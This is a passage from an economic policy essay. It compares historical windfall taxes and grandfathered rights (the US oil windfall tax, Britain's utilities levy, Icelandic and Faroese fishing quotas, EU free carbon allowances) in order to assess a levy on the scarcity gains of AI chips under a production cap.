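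The tax survived its main court challenge. Independent producers and landowners sued for refunds because the Act exempted some oil from northern Alaska, and the Constitution requires excises to be "uniform throughout the United States". A federal court in Wyoming agreed and struck down the whole tax. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in June 1983. It held that Congress may choose which class of things to tax, and may even define the class by geography if it has neutral reasons. Here the reason was cost, since an average onshore well cost about $3.2 million in Alaska, compared with $292,000 in Louisiana.

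Under *Ptasynski*, Congress could probably tax older chips more heavily than new ones without breaking the uniformity rule. The Court did not need to decide whether taxing a windfall wrongs people who invested earlier. Unlike the 1934 tax on silver, the Act did not test how far back a tax may reach, because it applied only to oil sold from 1 March 1980, a month before Carter signed it.

### Britain's tax on the privatized utilities

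Between 1984 and 1996, Conservative governments sold off Britain's telephone, gas, water, electricity, airport and railway companies, offering the public shares at fixed prices. The Labour opposition argued that the prices had been too low and promised to tax the companies. In July 1997, Labour's new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced "a new and one-off windfall tax" (*UK utilities hit by 'windfall' taxation plan*, Oil & Gas Journal).

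Nobody knew the price at which the state should have sold the companies, so Brown could not base the tax on it. The *Finance (No. 2) Act 1997* used a formula instead. Officials took a company's average annual profit for up to four years after its shares were first sold on the stock exchange (its flotation) and multiplied it by nine. They then subtracted the company's value at the flotation price. Parliament set the tax at 23 percent of the difference and barred companies from deducting it from other taxes, which American oil producers had done with theirs.

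Suppose the government sold a water company for £1,000 million, and the company then earned an average of £200 million a year. The formula values it at £1,800 million, so the windfall is £800 million and the tax £184 million. If its managers had cut costs and earned £10 million more in each of the four years, the windfall would have been £90 million larger and the tax £20.7 million higher, which is just over half of the extra £40 million in profit. The formula therefore taxed gains from good management in the same way as gains from a bargain price, although Labour's complaint was only about the price.

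The British windfall tax was at least hard to avoid, because the four years it covered were over before it became law and the Act told officials to disregard any money that companies had set aside in anticipation of it. *Labour and business taxes* (Bond, Klemm and Simpson, 2001) reports that the tax raised about £5.2 billion, Brown's target, in two instalments from more than 30 companies. The Independent's *Budget '97* (1997) put the bill for the two successors of British Gas at £704 million.

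The tax may not have fallen on the right people. Like the special taxes on property that Mill described, a tax on a company falls on whoever owns the shares when investors learn of it, and by 1997 many of the original buyers had sold. The Independent reported that about a quarter of the shares in a privatized company typically changed hands in the first few days of trading. Eleven of the twelve regional electricity companies had changed owners completely. Labour replied that most of the large institutional shareholders had stayed. The Independent's *Labour windfall begins to rot* reported that firms which had bought utilities after privatization asked for an exemption, arguing that the windfall had gone to the people they bought from. Bond and colleagues largely accepted this complaint. They thought the tax could not fully recover the gains of those who had bought cheaply, since the quickest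 to sell had done so long before, and that it hit shareholders who were unlucky in their timing.

Even the size of the windfall is in some doubt. Antoniou, Barr and Priestley (2000), in *Abnormal Stock Returns and Public Policy*, examined the high returns on electricity and water shares and found that whether the returns were abnormal depended crucially on the assumptions used. The 1997 formula set the size of the windfall by applying a multiple of nine to every company.

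### Does bearing the risk of loss give a right to the gain?

Investors in both industries said that high profits were the reward for risk. For example, an investment of 100 might be equally likely to return 160 or 60, for an average of 110. An investor who could safely get back 105 elsewhere might accept the risk for the extra 5.

If the government takes half of everything above 130 and gives nothing back on losses, a winner pays 15 and keeps 145, while a loser still has 60. The average falls to 102.5, which is less than the safe alternative, so the investor stays out.

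The 160 has to make up for the 60, so this tax is harsher than it seems from looking only at winners, who still make 45 percent. An oil company that drills several dry holes for each successful well must recover the cost of all of them from the successful one. In the talk *Is it time for a windfall tax?*, Adam (2022), an economist at Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, counts this one-sidedness among the main objections to windfall taxes: "No-one proposes windfall subsidies when the oil price falls!"

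The government could correct the bias by also covering half of any shortfall below 90. A loser would then have 75, and the average would return to 110. But the government would pay out 15 as often as it collected 15. Any tax that leaves investors' average return unchanged collects nothing from them on average, so a government that wants revenue from ordinary investment luck has to reduce the reward for taking risks.

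A levy that takes only the value added by an unforeseen cap avoids this difficulty, because it leaves the risks and rewards of the original investment unchanged. Someone who bought H100s in early 2023 weighed the chance of strong demand against the chance of a glut, and judged the purchase worthwhile without counting on a production cap.

Investors could object that they also bear the risk of unforeseen laws that hurt them. Over a lifetime of investing, gains from unexpected laws help offset losses from others, so a state that confiscated only the gains would lower the average return. That is a good reason to subtract losses caused by the state's other rules from the gain, but not to exempt the whole gain.

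Congress defended the oil tax on similar grounds. It thought that decontrol would give producers far more than "what most of them originally anticipated when they drilled their wells", and that producers had decided to produce much of their oil at the controlled price. This was only partly true. A 1975 law had scheduled all price controls to end by October 1981, so a company that drilled in 1976 could reasonably count on receiving the market price after a few years. But it could hardly have foreseen how high that price would be, since the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 had helped to double it. Imported oil cost about $13.25 in 1975, or about $20 in 1980 dollars. After the tax, a large company kept $18.68 on a barrel of its most heavily taxed oil, so it lost all of the unexpected gain and a little of what it might have counted on.

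The investment-risk argument is stronger in the British case. People who bought shares at privatization did not know how strictly the new regulators would hold down prices or how much cost the managers could cut. High profits in the first four years were one of the outcomes they had bet on. The state had also set the share price itself, and sellers cannot usually revise a price they later regret. The shareholders' weakest point was that other utilities' customers and taxpayers had not agreed to the bargain. Chip owners have a stronger case in one respect, because they bought at market prices from private companies and nobody can say that the public sold to them too cheaply. But their gain from a cap, like the oil producers' gain from decontrol, would come from a later act of government rather than from the business they had chosen to enter.

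The oil tiers also show that the risk argument should count most for new investment. Profits from new wells could encourage exploration, but the old wells had already been drilled. On that reasoning, a levy should fall mainly on chips that were in service before anyone expected a cap, and more lightly on replacements that still have to be designed, made and installed. Owners would have little reason to switch off the older chips, because a levy on the margin above a baseline price leaves enough to pay for electricity and staff.

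### Buyers who expect a cap

The argument changes if buyers saw the cap coming. Suppose a chip costing 100 will return 110 on average without a cap and 140 with one, and buyers think the two equally likely. The average return is 125, so buyers who want the same 10 percent as before will pay up to about 113.60 for the chip. If the state takes the added 30 when a cap arrives, these buyers are left with 110 whether or not there is a cap, which is less than they paid.

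Such a buyer can fairly say that the prospect of a cap helped justify the purchase. The manufacturer or earlier owner who sold the chip for 113.60 has already received 13.60 of the windfall, and a levy on holders would not recover that money. The British utilities tax missed early sellers in the same way.

A government might still refuse to protect a bet on its own policy. Societies let investors keep the rewards of ordinary risk partly because it gets useful things built. Stockpiling before a shortage can be useful too. A merchant who stores grain ahead of a bad harvest leaves people with more to eat, and extra chips bought before a cap would make computing cheaper while the cap lasted. But the cap would exist to hold computing capacity down, and the stockpile would leave more capacity in private hands on the first day, so letting stockpilers keep the gain would reward them for weakening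 the policy.

Much depends on whether buyers had reason to expect the levy as well as the cap. Oil producers had years of warning. President Gerald Ford proposed a windfall tax alongside decontrol in 1974, the Senate Finance Committee approved one in 1975 on condition that controls ended, and Carter proposed a related tax in 1977. Anyone who drilled in the hope of decontrol had good reason to expect a tax with it. Chip buyers have had access to public proposals for production caps since 2025, but few of those proposals mention taxing the resulting gains.

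If a government announced from the start that it would tax whatever a cap added to chip prices, buyers in the example would have no reason to pay more than 100. The stockpiler's profit would disappear before anyone had paid extra to get it. If the announcement came too late, the government could instead assess holdings as of an earlier date. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, notes that backdating an assessment to before taxpayers knew of a levy leaves them no chance to rearrange their assets. A backdated count of chips would also need a rule for machines bought after that date, or stockpilers would escape the tax altogether. The government could tax them too on what the cap added to prices, with credit for any premium they could prove they had paid.

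Even a well-designed levy would not stop all stockpiling. An AI company that feared a repeat of the March 2026 shortage might buy chips early to secure its supply, whether or not it expected to profit from a rise in their price.

### The promise that a levy will happen only once

Chennells, in *The windfall tax*, judged that the British tax should be economically efficient, provided that people believed it was a one-off, because a tax on the past cannot change what people have already done. That condition is hard to meet because a policy that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained this problem in 1977, in work for which they later shared a Nobel prize, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004)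 describes it as one of time consistency.

Fischer (1980), in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*, applied the idea to taxes on capital. *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency*, a set of UC Davis lecture notes, works through his two-period model. Households decide in the first period how much to save, and in the second the government has to raise money by taxing their capital or their labor. Beforehand, the government would like to promise a moderate tax on capital so that people save. Once they have saved, the capital exists whatever the tax, while a tax on labor would still discourage work. So the government taxes capital and leaves labor alone. Households expect this and save less, and everyone ends up poorer, even though the government wanted only what was best for them.

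Installed chips are capital of this kind. In the earlier example, an investor who saw a one-in-three chance of a tax on gains above 130 would expect 107.5 on average and might still invest. If the chance were two in three, the average would be 105, no better than the safe alternative. A levy already paid discourages investment in this way only if it makes the investor think another is more likely.

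Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Keen (2013), writing for the International Monetary Fund, warned that a capital levy (a one-time charge on wealth) was likely to be "very distorting" because a government that could impose one could also break other promises about tax. He relied on a 1989 survey by the economic historian Barry Eichengreen, who found only one clear success, in Japan after the Second World War. Elsewhere, long public debates gave the wealthy time to move their money abroad.

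O'Donovan replied that Eichengreen had looked almost entirely at levies after the First World War and had left out European levies after the Second, many of which raised much more. West Germany charged 50 percent. Taxpayers seem to have believed that these levies would not recur, because they could see that the war had caused them. O'Donovan concluded that a levy is more credible when its cause is plainly exceptional and the government doesn't also use it to pay for ordinary spending. His evidence shows that capital levies can work, but the experience of countries rebuilding after a world war may not predict how investors will respond when they can choose where to put their next data center.

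The record of windfall taxes is mixed. Kenneth Clarke, the Conservative chancellor, told the Commons in November 1995 that a utilities tax would damage investment (Hansard (1995)). His successor, after consulting the regulators, said in July 1997 that the companies could pay without any effect on investment (Hansard (1997)). Economics Observatory's *Levies on energy profits* found that later evaluations of the tax were mainly negative and pointed to weaker investor confidence and lost jobs. Those effects are difficult to isolate because regulators were cutting some of the same companies' prices at the time. Bond and colleagues observed in 2001 that Labour had kept its word and not gone on to tax banks or North Sea oil producers.

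That promise could not bind later governments. Britain had already put a special tax on banks in 1981, and in May 2022 a Conservative chancellor announced a new levy on energy profits, according to the Institute for Government. In the United States, Congress had 14 bills for new oil windfall taxes before it in early 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Windfall Profits Taxes* describes a later proposal that would have taken half of any rise in the oil price above its 2015–2019 average. An investor who looked at this history would expect a windfall tax whenever prices rose far enough to make one popular.

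A cap on chips could make a promise to tax only once even less believable. If governments reset the limit every year, each tightening would create a new windfall and a reason to tax it. Adam recommends that governments usually say in advance how much tax will be due in which circumstances. The American oil tax came closer to this than the British utilities tax, because its formula applied to future sales and stopped collecting when prices fell. If the government published a formula for chips that charged a fixed share of the difference between the market price and an estimated price without the cap, it would not have to promise never to tax again.

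Deterring investment would also do less harm than usual while the cap was binding. The cap would already fix how many chips could be made, and buyers would still want all of them as long as the levy took less than the scarcity rent. But if investors came to think that a government would tax away ordinary profits too, they might spend less on things the cap does not limit, such as power plants, data centers and the design of better chips.

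## Fishing quotas in Iceland and the Faroe Islands: rights given for past use

Fishing quotas resemble grandfathered chips more closely than oil wells or utilities do. The state limits an activity because too much of it does harm, lets those already doing it continue, and makes newcomers pay to enter. In 1984 Iceland gave free quotas to the owners of vessels with a record of catches, and Icelanders have argued about the resulting gains ever since. The Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, gave license holders ten years' warning that their rights would end.

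### How catch records became an asset

*Changing Rules for Regulation of Icelandic Fisheries* (Matthíasson 2000) describes how Iceland's diplomats worked from the 1950s to the mid-1970s to persuade other countries that Icelanders should control the waters up to 200 nautical miles from their coast. Iceland's own fleet could still take too many fish. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the government limited the total catch of cod and other bottom-dwelling species in 1976 but found the limits hard to uphold. In 1977 it limited the number of days each vessel could fish, but this did not stop new vessels from joining the fleet.

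In 1984 the Icelandic government gave each vessel its own quota. A vessel's share of the total catch depended on its share over the previous three years, with allowances for vessels that had been out of service or had only recently joined the fleet. An owner whose vessel had landed 1 percent of the cod could expect about 1 percent of the new total, for example 2,500 tonnes out of 250,000, and paid nothing for it. Cod stocks were in poor condition and the fleet had to fish less, so at first the quotas only reduced owners' losses.

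The Fisheries Management Act of 1990 made the shares permanent and transferable. From 1991 an owner could sell a share, or lease out a year's quota instead of fishing it. But under the Act's first article, the fish stocks are the common property of the Icelandic nation, and an allocation of quota gives nobody ownership of them.

The gains took time to appear. *Resource Rent and its Distribution in Iceland's Fisheries* (2020) estimates that the fisheries produced little rent in the late 1990s but an average of $380 million a year from 2008 to 2017, or about 17 percent of the industry's export value. About 20 percent of the rent went to the public, which owned the fish, through a fishing fee and corporate taxes. About 40 percent went to the companies still fishing, and another 40 percent to people who had received quota for free and then sold it.

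### The Supreme Court and the Human Rights Committee

Iceland's Supreme Court first ruled on the system in December 1998. The fisheries ministry had refused Valdimar Jóhannesson a fishing permit because the law reserved permits for vessels already in the fleet and their replacements. The court held that this rule violated the constitution's guarantees of equality and freedom of occupation. Parliament responded by opening permits to any registered, seaworthy vessel. But a permit was of little use without quota, which newcomers still had to buy or lease from existing holders.

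In the Vatneyri case of April 2000, named after a vessel that had fished without quota, the court upheld the allocation by past catch. The majority reasoned that Parliament had objective grounds for protecting people who had invested in fishing. It added that quota was permanent only in that changing or abolishing it required a statute, and that Parliament could attach conditions to it or charge more for it. Holders therefore kept their quota without a constitutional guarantee that they would keep the rent from it.

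Two fishermen, Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson, bought a vessel that had a permit but no quota. The authorities refused to allocate them any, so they leased quota from other holders at prices they called exorbitant. In 2001 they fished without quota and reported themselves to test the law. The Icelandic courts convicted and fined them, and they then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

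In October 2007, the committee found by twelve votes to six that Iceland had violated the covenant's guarantee of equal treatment. It accepted that protecting fish was a legitimate aim and that any quota system favors those who hold quota. But it objected that, although allocation by past catch might have been reasonable as a temporary measure, the 1990 Act had made it permanent and turned a right to use public property into something close to private property. Holders who stopped fishing could sell or lease their quota at market prices, whereas the committee thought unused quota should return to the state for fair reallocation. It asked Iceland to compensate the two men and review the system.

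Some of the dissenters thought that Iceland had struck a reasonable balance between individual fishers and the general interest, and that the two men could buy or lease quota like anyone else. Others argued that a human rights body should give governments wide latitude to regulate the economy. The committee's views are not binding in the way a court judgment is. Iceland declined to pay compensation, and the UN Human Rights Committee (2008) listed its dialogue with the government as ongoing. In 2009 Iceland opened a small coastal summer fishery to boats without quota.

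The committee's reasoning applies only partly to chips. An H100 was never public property, so letting its owner keep it does not turn a public resource into a private one. Permission to buy new chips under a cap is different, because the state creates it. If a government gave existing holders a permanent, tradable right to all replacements, it would repeat the features the committee criticized in Iceland.

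### The fishing fee

Iceland introduced a low fishing fee in 2004, and a 2012 law raised it sharply. According to Towers, in *Iceland Trebles Price of Fishing Tariffs*, the charge almost trebled to 13 billion krónur (€84 million), and the vessel owners' federation complained that it was simply a tax. An article in the newspaper Heimildin puts the revenue since 2012 at about 100 billion krónur. The Government of Iceland says the fee is meant to cover what the state spends on managing fisheries and to give the nation a direct and visible share of the returns.

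Since 2019 the fee has been one third of the estimated profit from catching each species, based on results from two years earlier. The estimate depends on the value of the fish when landed. Many Icelandic fishing companies also own processing plants, so they sell much of their catch to themselves. A low internal price moves profit from the vessel to the plant, where the fee does not apply. An act of July 2025 replaced these internal prices for the main species. Baird Maritime reports that officials now use prices from Norway and from Icelandic fish markets for cod, haddock, herring, mackerel and blue whiting. A levy on chips would face the same problem with AI companies that run their own machines, and could likewise use prices from the open rental market.

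The fisheries minister called the change a "correction", while Iceland Monitor's *Heated debate over proposed fishing fee hike went late into the night* (2025) reported that it could double the charges. The Government of Iceland's *Mat á áhrifum frumvarps um veiðigjald fyrir greiðendur* (2025) estimated the effect on individual fishing companies by applying the new method to 2023. Vísir's fee would have risen from 316 million to 507 million krónur, and Huginn's from 130 million to 301 million. Parliament passed the act after 160 hours of debate, the longest in its history, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country*. The act, Stjórnartíðindi's *Lög um breytingu á lögum um veiðigjald* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

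Evidence on the effects so far comes mostly from people with a stake in the outcome. Fish Farmer's *Industry anger as Iceland fishing fees bill goes through* quotes the industry association, which said within days of the vote that the increase was already doing harm. In October 2026 the chief executive of Brim, a large fishing company, said that fees had fallen since the previous year and that nobody dared to invest because the formula was so unpredictable (Gunnarsson, 2026, *Veiðigjöldin lækkað en ekki hækkað á þessu ári*). Total payments can fall even when rates rise, if companies catch less fish or cheaper fish. The 2026 rate is 50.79 krónur a kilogram for cod and 4.37 for herring, according to Stjórnartíðindi's *Auglýsing um veiðigjald 2026* (2025).

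Another article in Heimildin disputes the assumption that companies will pay the fee by cutting investment. Economic reasoning supports the article on the size of the catch, because the quota fixes it and a company that keeps two thirds of the profit still has reason to fish. But a fee on estimated profit takes part of the return on a better vessel, and a rule that moves fees in an unexpected direction makes any investment harder to plan.

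### Ten years' notice in the Faroe Islands

In 2007 the Faroese parliament voted unanimously to end all existing fishing rights on 31 December 2017, but did not decide what would replace them, according to Nordixis' *Faroe Business Report 2016* (2016). The government did not appoint a commission to propose a new system until January 2016, when uncertainty was already spreading through the industry.

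The old licenses ended on schedule. The Government of the Faroe Islands (2018) announced that the fish belonged to the Faroese people, that licenses could never become private property, and that holders could transfer them only through a public auction. Shetland News' *Faroese nationalise fishing quota* (2018) reported that the new licenses ran for eight years at first. But existing companies kept most of their quota. World Fishing reports that the government auctioned 25 percent of the quotas for mackerel, herring, blue whiting and some distant-water species, and allocated the other 75 percent to companies with a record in those fisheries. If those quotas later grew, the government would auction the increase, and it would also tax companies on quota that it had not auctioned. A law in force since January 2020 attaches fishing rights to the owner of a particular vessel, according to Faroese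 Seafood's *Fisheries Management in the Faroe Islands*.

When the state ends a right with long notice, the holder loses only part of its value. Suppose a license earns 10 a year and buyers want a return of 10 percent. As a permanent right, it is worth 100. If the state announces that the license will end in ten years, its value drops to about 61. The holder loses about 39 at once but collects ten more years of income. Someone who buys the license five years later pays about 38, the value of its remaining five years, and so has no ground for complaint when it ends. Notice also weakens any claim to legal protection of expectations, since nobody can reasonably expect to keep a right after its published end date.

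Ten years' notice would be far too long for chips, which typically last only a few years. Holders would collect the whole windfall and scrap the machines before the notice ran out. Notice would be more useful if it applied to the right to buy replacements. A government could let holders replace worn-out chips for, say, three years and announce on the day of the cap that it would auction all later permits. The Faroese example suggests that it should publish the new rules at the same time, so that data center operators could use the notice period to plan for them.

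### Effort, foresight and contribution

Quota holders and chip owners might say they deserve their gains. People deserve a benefit only if something about them makes it fitting, and in economic life the reasons usually given are effort, foresight and contribution to what others enjoy.

Effort poorly explains who received quota in Iceland. Vessel owners got it, while the deckhands who had hauled in the same fish got none. A skipper who had fished for thirty years and sold his boat in 1979 also got nothing. Owners had already received the ordinary reward for their effort when they sold the fish.

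Contribution is a more difficult case. Fish in the sea became valuable to Icelandic companies partly because the state had won control of the waters and then limited the catch. Heavy fishing in the years that counted toward quota had helped to create the need for limits. But quota holders later concentrated quota on fewer vessels, which cut the cost of fishing. Even those who sold their quota and left contributed in a sense, because their departure made a smaller fleet possible. However, the efficiency gains from these individual transferable quotas (ITQs) have fallen well short of their estimated potential, according to Byrne's doctoral thesis, *Insights into the performance of Iceland's ITQ system* (2021). The holders' contribution could justify part of the $380 million a year, but not all of it.

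The economist Israel Kirzner offered the best-known defense of gains from foresight in *Discovery, Capitalism, and Distributive Justice* (1989). He argued that an entrepreneur who notices an opportunity everyone else has missed has in a sense created the profit. If oranges are cheap in one town and would sell for more in another, nobody can profit from the difference until someone notices it. Kirzner compared this to the rule of finders, keepers. He called the ability to notice such opportunities alertness, and distinguished it from both hard work and pure luck.

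In the earlier example, demand added 65 cents an hour to the rent of an H100, and a cap added another 40. A cloud company that bought chips because it foresaw the boom in AI agents has a good claim under Kirzner's argument to the 65 cents from demand. An AI company that bought the same chips to train its own models was not looking for a rise in rents and did not notice one coming. Neither company discovered the 40 cents from the cap, since they would have received it even if they had bought the chips by mistake.

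The speculator who foresaw the cap and stockpiled chips is the buyer who best fits Kirzner's description. But Kirzner did not think that all alertness was useful. In a 1979 essay on regulation, he warned that restrictions create profit opportunities that would not otherwise exist, and he called the resulting search for profit "superfluous". The speculator may have been cleverer than everyone else, but discovered only that the state was about to make computing scarce.

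Holders could reply that luck affects every income. A cloud company that foresaw the boom was lucky to have the money to act on it, and if income that depends on luck is undeserved, nobody deserves anything. This reply succeeds against the view that people deserve only what they control completely. But it does not show that holders deserve the 40 cents, because owners receive the same extra amount for each hour they rent out, whether they run their fleets well or badly.

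Even if holders do not deserve a gain, they do not necessarily owe it to anyone. People keep gifts and lottery prizes that they did nothing to deserve. The treasury did not earn the 40 cents either, and a firm that the cap shut out may have worked no harder than the holders. Showing that holders do not deserve the windfall removes one reason for letting them keep it, but taking it requires a further argument, such as that the public created the increase in value.

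### The argument from prior use

Holders can also argue that they were there first. The English philosopher John Locke held that people may make unowned land their own by working it, provided they waste nothing and leave "enough and as good" for others. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, extended this to resources that nobody can fence. In his example, fishers invest in rods, trawlers or whole fleets while a lake has plenty of fish. When the stock comes under threat, the community closes the lake to newcomers and gives each fisher a quota based on past use. If it acts too late, it must cut everyone back, but it should still give some weight to investments made while there was enough for all. Bovens argues that emission limits should similarly respect countries' past use of the atmosphere. Governments have also followed this idea in giving companies free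 carbon allowances.

For chips, the shared resource would be the amount of AI computing that the world can run without unacceptable danger. Early buyers used some of it when there was still enough for everyone. Bovens's argument gives them a reasonable claim to keep running their machines, but a much weaker claim to the higher price, as he shows with an example from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Several well owners compete to sell water until every well but one runs dry, and the remaining owner can charge whatever thirsty people will pay. Nozick thought that the owner might be entitled to do so if good care had saved the well, but not if it had survived by luck.

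Bovens explains the difference by applying Locke's two conditions after the first acquisition as well, though less strictly. An owner's right weakens as the harm to others grows, and weakens further if the owner has taken poor care of the property. Like the lucky well owner, a chip owner under a cap has done nothing to cause the scarcity. But many firms own chips, and lacking an H100 is rarely as serious as lacking water.

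How serious it is to be left out depends on who is left out. Bovens sees little wrong with giving licenses for pleasure boats on a crowded lake to existing boat owners, since others can buy a license, go elsewhere or take up another hobby. But he thinks it would be close to "moral madness" to fix each country's emissions permanently at its early share, because poor countries could not develop. A start-up that has to rent chips from a holder is like the would-be boater. A country with almost no chips at the start of a cap lasting decades might be closer to the poor countries, if computing became necessary for ordinary economic growth.

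Even a sound claim from prior use should weaken over time. Bovens observes that an heir cannot take much credit for the work that saved the family's well, and he wants historical shares to gradually become more equal. Chips wear out much sooner than a well passes to the next generation. If a claim rests on having bought certain machines before the cap, it applies to those machines and gives little reason to grant their replacements priority.

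Most philosophers who write about climate reject grandfathering as a principle of justice. Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, summarizes their objections. Simon Caney objects that it ignores need and rewards those who caused the problem. Carl Knight finds it absurd that emitting carbon should in itself entitle anyone to emit more. Kamminga thinks grandfathering can be fair but doubts that coming first is a good enough reason. He bases the claim to grandfathered rights on having created a resource through knowledge and investment. If that argument carried over to chips, it would favor the companies that designed and made them over those that bought them.

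Rudolf Schuessler gives another reason, which Kamminga also describes. People who built their lives around fossil fuels before they knew the danger suffered bad luck when the facts came out, and should have time to adjust. This reason fits Iceland in 1984, when owners had to cut their catches, but not a cap that raises the value of every chip in service, since holders have no loss to adjust to. It would matter if the same law banned large training runs and left some holders with machines they could no longer use profitably.

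### When the first holder has already left

All these arguments concern people who received a right for free, but many of Iceland's quota holders bought theirs. Suppose a quota earns 8 a year and buyers want a return of 8 percent. The first holder, who paid nothing, sells it for 100 and retires. The buyer earns an ordinary 8 percent and has no windfall. If the state then introduces a fee of 4 a year, the quota's value falls to 50. The buyer bears that loss, and the first holder keeps the whole windfall.

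As the original holders of a privilege sell out, it becomes harder to withdraw, because withdrawing it hurts people who never profited from it. Economists call this a transitional gains trap, a term Gordon Tullock introduced in 1975. Byrne, Oostdijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Transitional Gains Trap in Grandfathered Individual Transferable Quota Fisheries*, proposed a way to measure how far this has gone. They take what holders have spent on quota, subtract the windfall profits that offset this spending, and divide the result by the value of all quota. At 100 percent, holders would have paid in full for all their quota. For Iceland they calculated 29 percent by 2016, which suggests the trap was not a major obstacle to reform, though the figure varied by species and with the assumptions. The measure can also fall over time, so delay does not always make reform less fair.

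As Mill saw with land, a charge of this kind falls on whoever owns the asset when the state announces it. Suppose an H100 would be worth $20,000 without a cap and is worth $30,000 with one. If the law that creates the cap also imposes an annual levy equal to the whole scarcity rent, a buyer will pay only $20,000, so the original holder bears the levy even after selling the chip. If the levy comes a year later, those who have already sold their chips keep the extra $10,000 and the buyers bear the levy.

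A government that acted late could tax the sellers on their gains and exempt buyers to the extent that they had paid the scarcity price. It would need to know who owned which chips on the day of the cap. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would produce much of that information, since it requires owners to declare large clusters within 120 days. By the time the government imposed the tax, some sellers would have spent the money, moved it abroad or gone out of business.

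Chips used as loan collateral raise a similar problem. Suppose a company borrows $24,000 against an H100 worth $30,000, and a late levy then reduces the chip's value to $20,000. If the chip is the company's only asset, it can default and let the lender take the chip. The lender loses $4,000, and the company's owners may already have paid themselves the cash. Like the later buyer of quota, the lender relied on the full market price and received no windfall. Giving lenders priority over the levy would protect them but would also let holders shelter their gains by borrowing as much as possible.

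Icelandic law addresses part of this problem. Owners cannot pledge quota separately from the vessel, and they need the lender's consent before moving quota off a pledged vessel. These rules protect lenders against owners' actions, but not against a new fee. Loans that companies took out before a chip cap are easier to deal with, because the lender accepted the chip as security at its old value, and a levy on the scarcity rent alone would leave that value intact.

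## Free carbon allowances: windfalls under a European cap

In 2005 the European Union (EU) began to limit carbon dioxide emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Under its emissions trading system, governments issue a fixed number of allowances, which companies can trade, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide. Each year, plant operators must surrender enough allowances to cover the previous year's emissions. Member states had to give away at least 95 percent of the allowances from 2005 to 2007 and at least 90 percent from 2008 to 2012, mostly to plants that already existed. Power companies charged their customers for these free allowances, and several governments tried to take the money back.

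Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, put the first period's allocation at more than 2.2 billion allowances a year, about 60 percent of them for the power sector. They thought a main purpose of free allocation was to win the support of large emitters. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2013), usually called *Iberdrola*, instead described free allocation as a temporary measure to keep firms competitive while the system started up, not as a subsidy.

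### Why power companies charged for free allowances

Using a free allowance has an opportunity cost, because the company could sell it instead. Suppose an allowance trades at €20 and a gas-fired station emits 0.48 tonnes for each megawatt-hour of electricity. If fuel and other running costs come to €40 per megawatt-hour and electricity sells for €45, the station earns €5 by generating, but the company could earn €9.60 by leaving it idle and selling the 0.48 allowances. The company will therefore run the station only when electricity sells for at least €49.60, whether it bought the allowances or received them free.

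In a competitive wholesale market, the most expensive station needed to meet demand sets the price that every producer receives. If that is the gas-fired station, the price of all electricity rises by €9.60. The table uses Sijm and colleagues' emission figures and assumes that free allowances cover all of a station's emissions.

| Station | Tonnes per MWh | Value of allowances used | Gain per MWh if they are free | Gain per MWh if the company buys them |
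|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.48 | €9.60 | €9.60 | €0 |
| Coal | 0.85 | €17.00 | €9.60 | −€7.40 |
| Nuclear | 0 | €0 | €9.60 | €9.60 |

The nuclear station receives no allowances but gains as much as the others. Its owner profits because a cap on emissions has raised its competitors' costs.

An AI company that bought H100s before a cap would face the same choice as the gas station. If it could rent out a chip for $2.75 an hour, using the chip to serve its own customers would cost it $2.75 an hour in lost rent, no matter how little it had paid for the chip. So letting holders keep their chips on the old terms would not keep AI services cheap.

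### How much customers paid

Sijm and colleagues compared prices for electricity to be delivered in 2006 with the cost of fuel and allowances during 2005. They estimated that Dutch power companies passed on about 80 percent of the value of allowances. For Germany they found 60 percent at times of low demand and 117 percent at peak times. The 117 percent probably includes the effect of rising gas prices, since gas-fired power plants set the German price in some peak hours. Their overall range was 60 to 100 percent. Companies had reasons to pass on slightly less than the full value. Large profits might provoke the government to intervene, and a company that produced more now might receive more free allowances later.

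Later work on Spain supports the upper part of that range. In *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, Fabra and Reguant (2014) used detailed data on companies' bids and found that the companies passed on almost the full cost. *Pass-Through of Emissions Charges in Electricity Markets* (2014), an NBER summary, reports that each extra euro of emissions costs raised wholesale prices by more than 80 cents on average. Electricity users barely cut back when prices rose, so the companies had little reason to absorb the cost.

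Sijm and colleagues simulated the power markets of Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands and found that, at a carbon price of €20 a tonne, free allowances were worth between €5.3 billion and €7.7 billion a year to power companies. The effect of higher electricity prices alone ranged from a gain of €5.9 billion to a loss of €0.5 billion, depending mainly on how much demand fell and how strongly companies competed. They estimated the total windfall in the Netherlands at €300 million to €600 million a year.

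British power companies received far more free allowances than they needed to cover their losses from the cap, according to figures from the consultancy IPA that Sijm and colleagues also report. The companies received allowances for 134 million tonnes a year and emitted 157 million, so they had to buy the rest, but they still gained about £800 million a year. IPA calculated that the industry as a whole would have broken even with free allowances for only 45 million tonnes, a third of what it got, though individual companies would have done better or worse.

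### Auctioning from 2013

A 2009 EU directive made auctioning the basic method of allocation and required it for the power sector from 2013. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006) had recommended auctioning in a working-paper version of their study. According to Carbon Pulse, a carbon-market news service, power producers in most EU countries no longer get free allowances. Industries that compete with foreign producers still receive some, because they can't raise prices as easily.

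The directive gave two reasons for auctioning that also apply to chips. It would eliminate windfall profits, and it would put newcomers on the same footing as existing plants. An auction does put newcomers on the same footing, since everyone pays the same price, but it eliminates only some of the windfall profits. It collects €9.60 from the gas station and €17 from the coal station, while the nuclear station keeps its whole gain (last column of the table). The EU later addressed gains of that kind with a revenue cap in 2022.

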